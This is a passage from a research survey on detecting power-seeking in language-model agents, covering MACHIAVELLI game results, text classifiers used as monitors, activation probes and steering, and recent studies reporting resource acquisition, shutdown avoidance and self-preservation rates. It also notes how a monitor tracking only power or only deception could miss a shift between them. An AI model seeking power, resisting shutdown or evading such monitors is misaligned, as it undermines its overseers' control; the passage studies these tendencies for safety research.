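This measures something different from POWER. Each choice leads to one fixed next scene, so researchers can label an option by the scene it leads to, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) does. The label then measures the player's influence in that scene, not what the choice makes possible ten scenes later. Taking a guard's key might score almost nothing although it opens half the castle, while a rousing speech might score highly even if it has no later effect.

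Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns are relative to an agent that picks at random.

| Agent | Points | Power | Deception | All ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning for points | 29.7 | 163.7 | 141.8 | 162.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for harmful choices in training | 27.7 | 106.3 | 98.4 | 105.7 |
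| Llama 2 7B, prompted to score points | 12.8 | 101.0 | 107.4 | 103.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted to behave well | 12.4 | 99.4 | 108.0 | 97.0 |

Training for points alone made the agent use far more power than an agent playing at random. The penalty removed most of the excess and lowered the score by only two points, so much of that power wasn't needed to do well. But the results varied widely between games. The points-only agent's score for physical power averaged 173 with a standard deviation of 193, so a few games probably account for much of the rise.

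Llama 2 7B played barely better than chance, so its power score is not evidence about stronger models. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that in the original experiments, GPT-4 showed a sharp trade-off between succeeding at the games and behaving ethically.

### Scoring the options from their text

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried to correct the trained agent without retraining it. They trained a separate language model to read a scene and each listed action, then estimate whether the action had a given label. They mixed its preferences with the agent's own:

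new probability = (1 − α) · agent's probability + α · classifier's probability.

With α at 0.5, the power score fell from 163.7 to 96.4 on average, but points fell from 29.7 to 15.6.

The classifiers score every option before the agent chooses, as a warning system would need to. They found 85 per cent of the options that involved physical power, but their F1 score of 0.192 implies that only about one in nine of the options they flagged did involve it. For money, about three in ten flagged options were correct. This is again the problem of rare positives, but in these games a false alarm loses the agent only a few points.

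In these games, using more power tended to go with more killing, physical harm and stealing, but less deception and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that scenes often offer a milder alternative, such as tricking a guard instead of killing him. An agent steered away from power could therefore lie more, and a monitor that tracked only power or only deception would miss the shift from one to the other.

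The classifiers are separate from the agent and label only what the text describes, so they can't show whether the agent has represented an option as a way to gain power.

### Steering through internal representations

*Representation Engineering* (2023) looked for a direction representing power in the activations of a Llama 2 model. The researchers used short scenarios that Pan and colleagues had ranked by how much power each contained, and asked the model to consider the amount of power in each one. They then took the differences between its activations on pairs of scenarios and used the direction along which these differences varied most. Readings of power along this direction were 72.5 per cent accurate, compared with 85.0 per cent for morality and over 90 per cent for probability and risk.

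A model can recognise that a general has power without being inclined to seek it. To measure that inclination, the researchers used a second pair of prompts, which told the model to speak as "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or as a docile one who avoids power. The resulting indicator became active when a model considered threatening children with a gun for money. But a matching indicator for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. The researchers accept that it may not reliably track intent, if the model has any. It could be reacting to the topic, one of the four states a detector may respond to.

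For the MACHIAVELLI games, the researchers trained small additions to the model's weights that pushed its activations towards those it would have if told to play a "power-seeking and immoral" character or a "power-aversive and moral" one. The table gives averages over 30 games.

| Model and steering | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
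| 7B, none | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, away from both | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, none | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, away from both | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering the model away from both power and immorality lowered the power score by 5 to 6 per cent while barely reducing reward. Steering towards them barely changed the power score in the larger model. The effect is small, and the prompts combined power with immorality, so the experiment can't show that the model has a separate representation of power that affects its choices. A general push towards good behaviour would lower both scores, since the harmful options in these games are often the powerful ones. The steering also applied to every word the model wrote, so it didn't identify which option the model was about to reject or choose.

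### Work from 2025 and 2026

A search for more recent work found no study that reads a power-seeking option from an agent's activations before the agent chooses it. Several studies come close, using different approaches.

Some studies measure only behaviour. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested seven frontier models and found average rates of 0.87 per cent for acquiring resources and 0.34 per cent for self-preservation. Calibrating the labels left 40 cases of power-seeking across all models, which is very few for training a probe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation and noted that neither tested resource acquisition or long-term preventive action.

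*Utility Engineering* (2025) scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and compared the scores with models' preferences. Larger models strongly disfavoured power based on physical force, but preferences for other kinds of power were moderately high at every size. A single label for "power" would not capture this difference.

Other work steers models without tracking the options they consider. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) did this by adding a sentence to the prompt. Behaviour such as avoiding shutdown appeared in 81.69 per cent of a Qwen model's answers with one sentence and 2.82 per cent with the opposite one. A probe trained on those two conditions could score well just by detecting which sentence the prompt contained.

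*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes questions about wanting influence and control, but these ask for a stated attitude, not a choice with later consequences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) steers activations during a choice between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios. It warns that choosing "KEEP" doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

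Decoding a network's next action from its activations looks feasible for harmless actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B moved around a grid. A probe on its post-reasoning activations predicted its next move with 66.49 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody seems to have combined a probe like this with options labelled for power.

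### An experiment on labelled options

MACHIAVELLI would be a reasonable place to study whether a model recognises power-seeking options. Because the games list every option in the text, decoding a rejected option would do little to prove that the model had considered it. The experiment would have to test whether the model represents how much power an option gives, whether that representation reflects more than the option's wording, and whether it affects the model's choice.

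1. Label each option by what it makes possible. The games have fixed branches and a set of achievements, so researchers could treat each achievement as one goal and count how many remain within reach. If taking the guard's key leaves seven of ten and walking away leaves three, the options score 0.7 and 0.3, a rough version of POWER.
2. Use the existing labels to separate innocent options from harmful ones. Buying the key and stealing it might leave the same achievements within reach. Comparing such pairs would show whether a probe detects power or wrongdoing.
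3. Train a probe on the activations for each option and test it on new games. Compare it with a classifier that reads only the text, and with a probe on another model reading the same scene.
4. Choose scenes where the same prompt sometimes leads the model to take the high-power option and sometimes not. Read the activations as it reasons, before it names an option, and shuffle the order of the list so that the probe can't rely on position.
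5. Lower the signal for the high-power option without changing the rest of the scene, and check whether the model chooses it less often. Raise it in runs where the model would have rejected the option, and check whether it switches. Random changes of the same size should have less effect.

If the probe gives the option to steal the key the same high score whether or not the model goes on to steal it, the probe is detecting a property of the option. That might help an auditor, but it couldn't predict the theft. A score that rises only in runs that end in theft, before the model has written anything that reveals the coming theft, would be much closer to a warning. But if the text classifier did just as well, researchers would have no reason to look inside the model, at least in games that list every option in the text.
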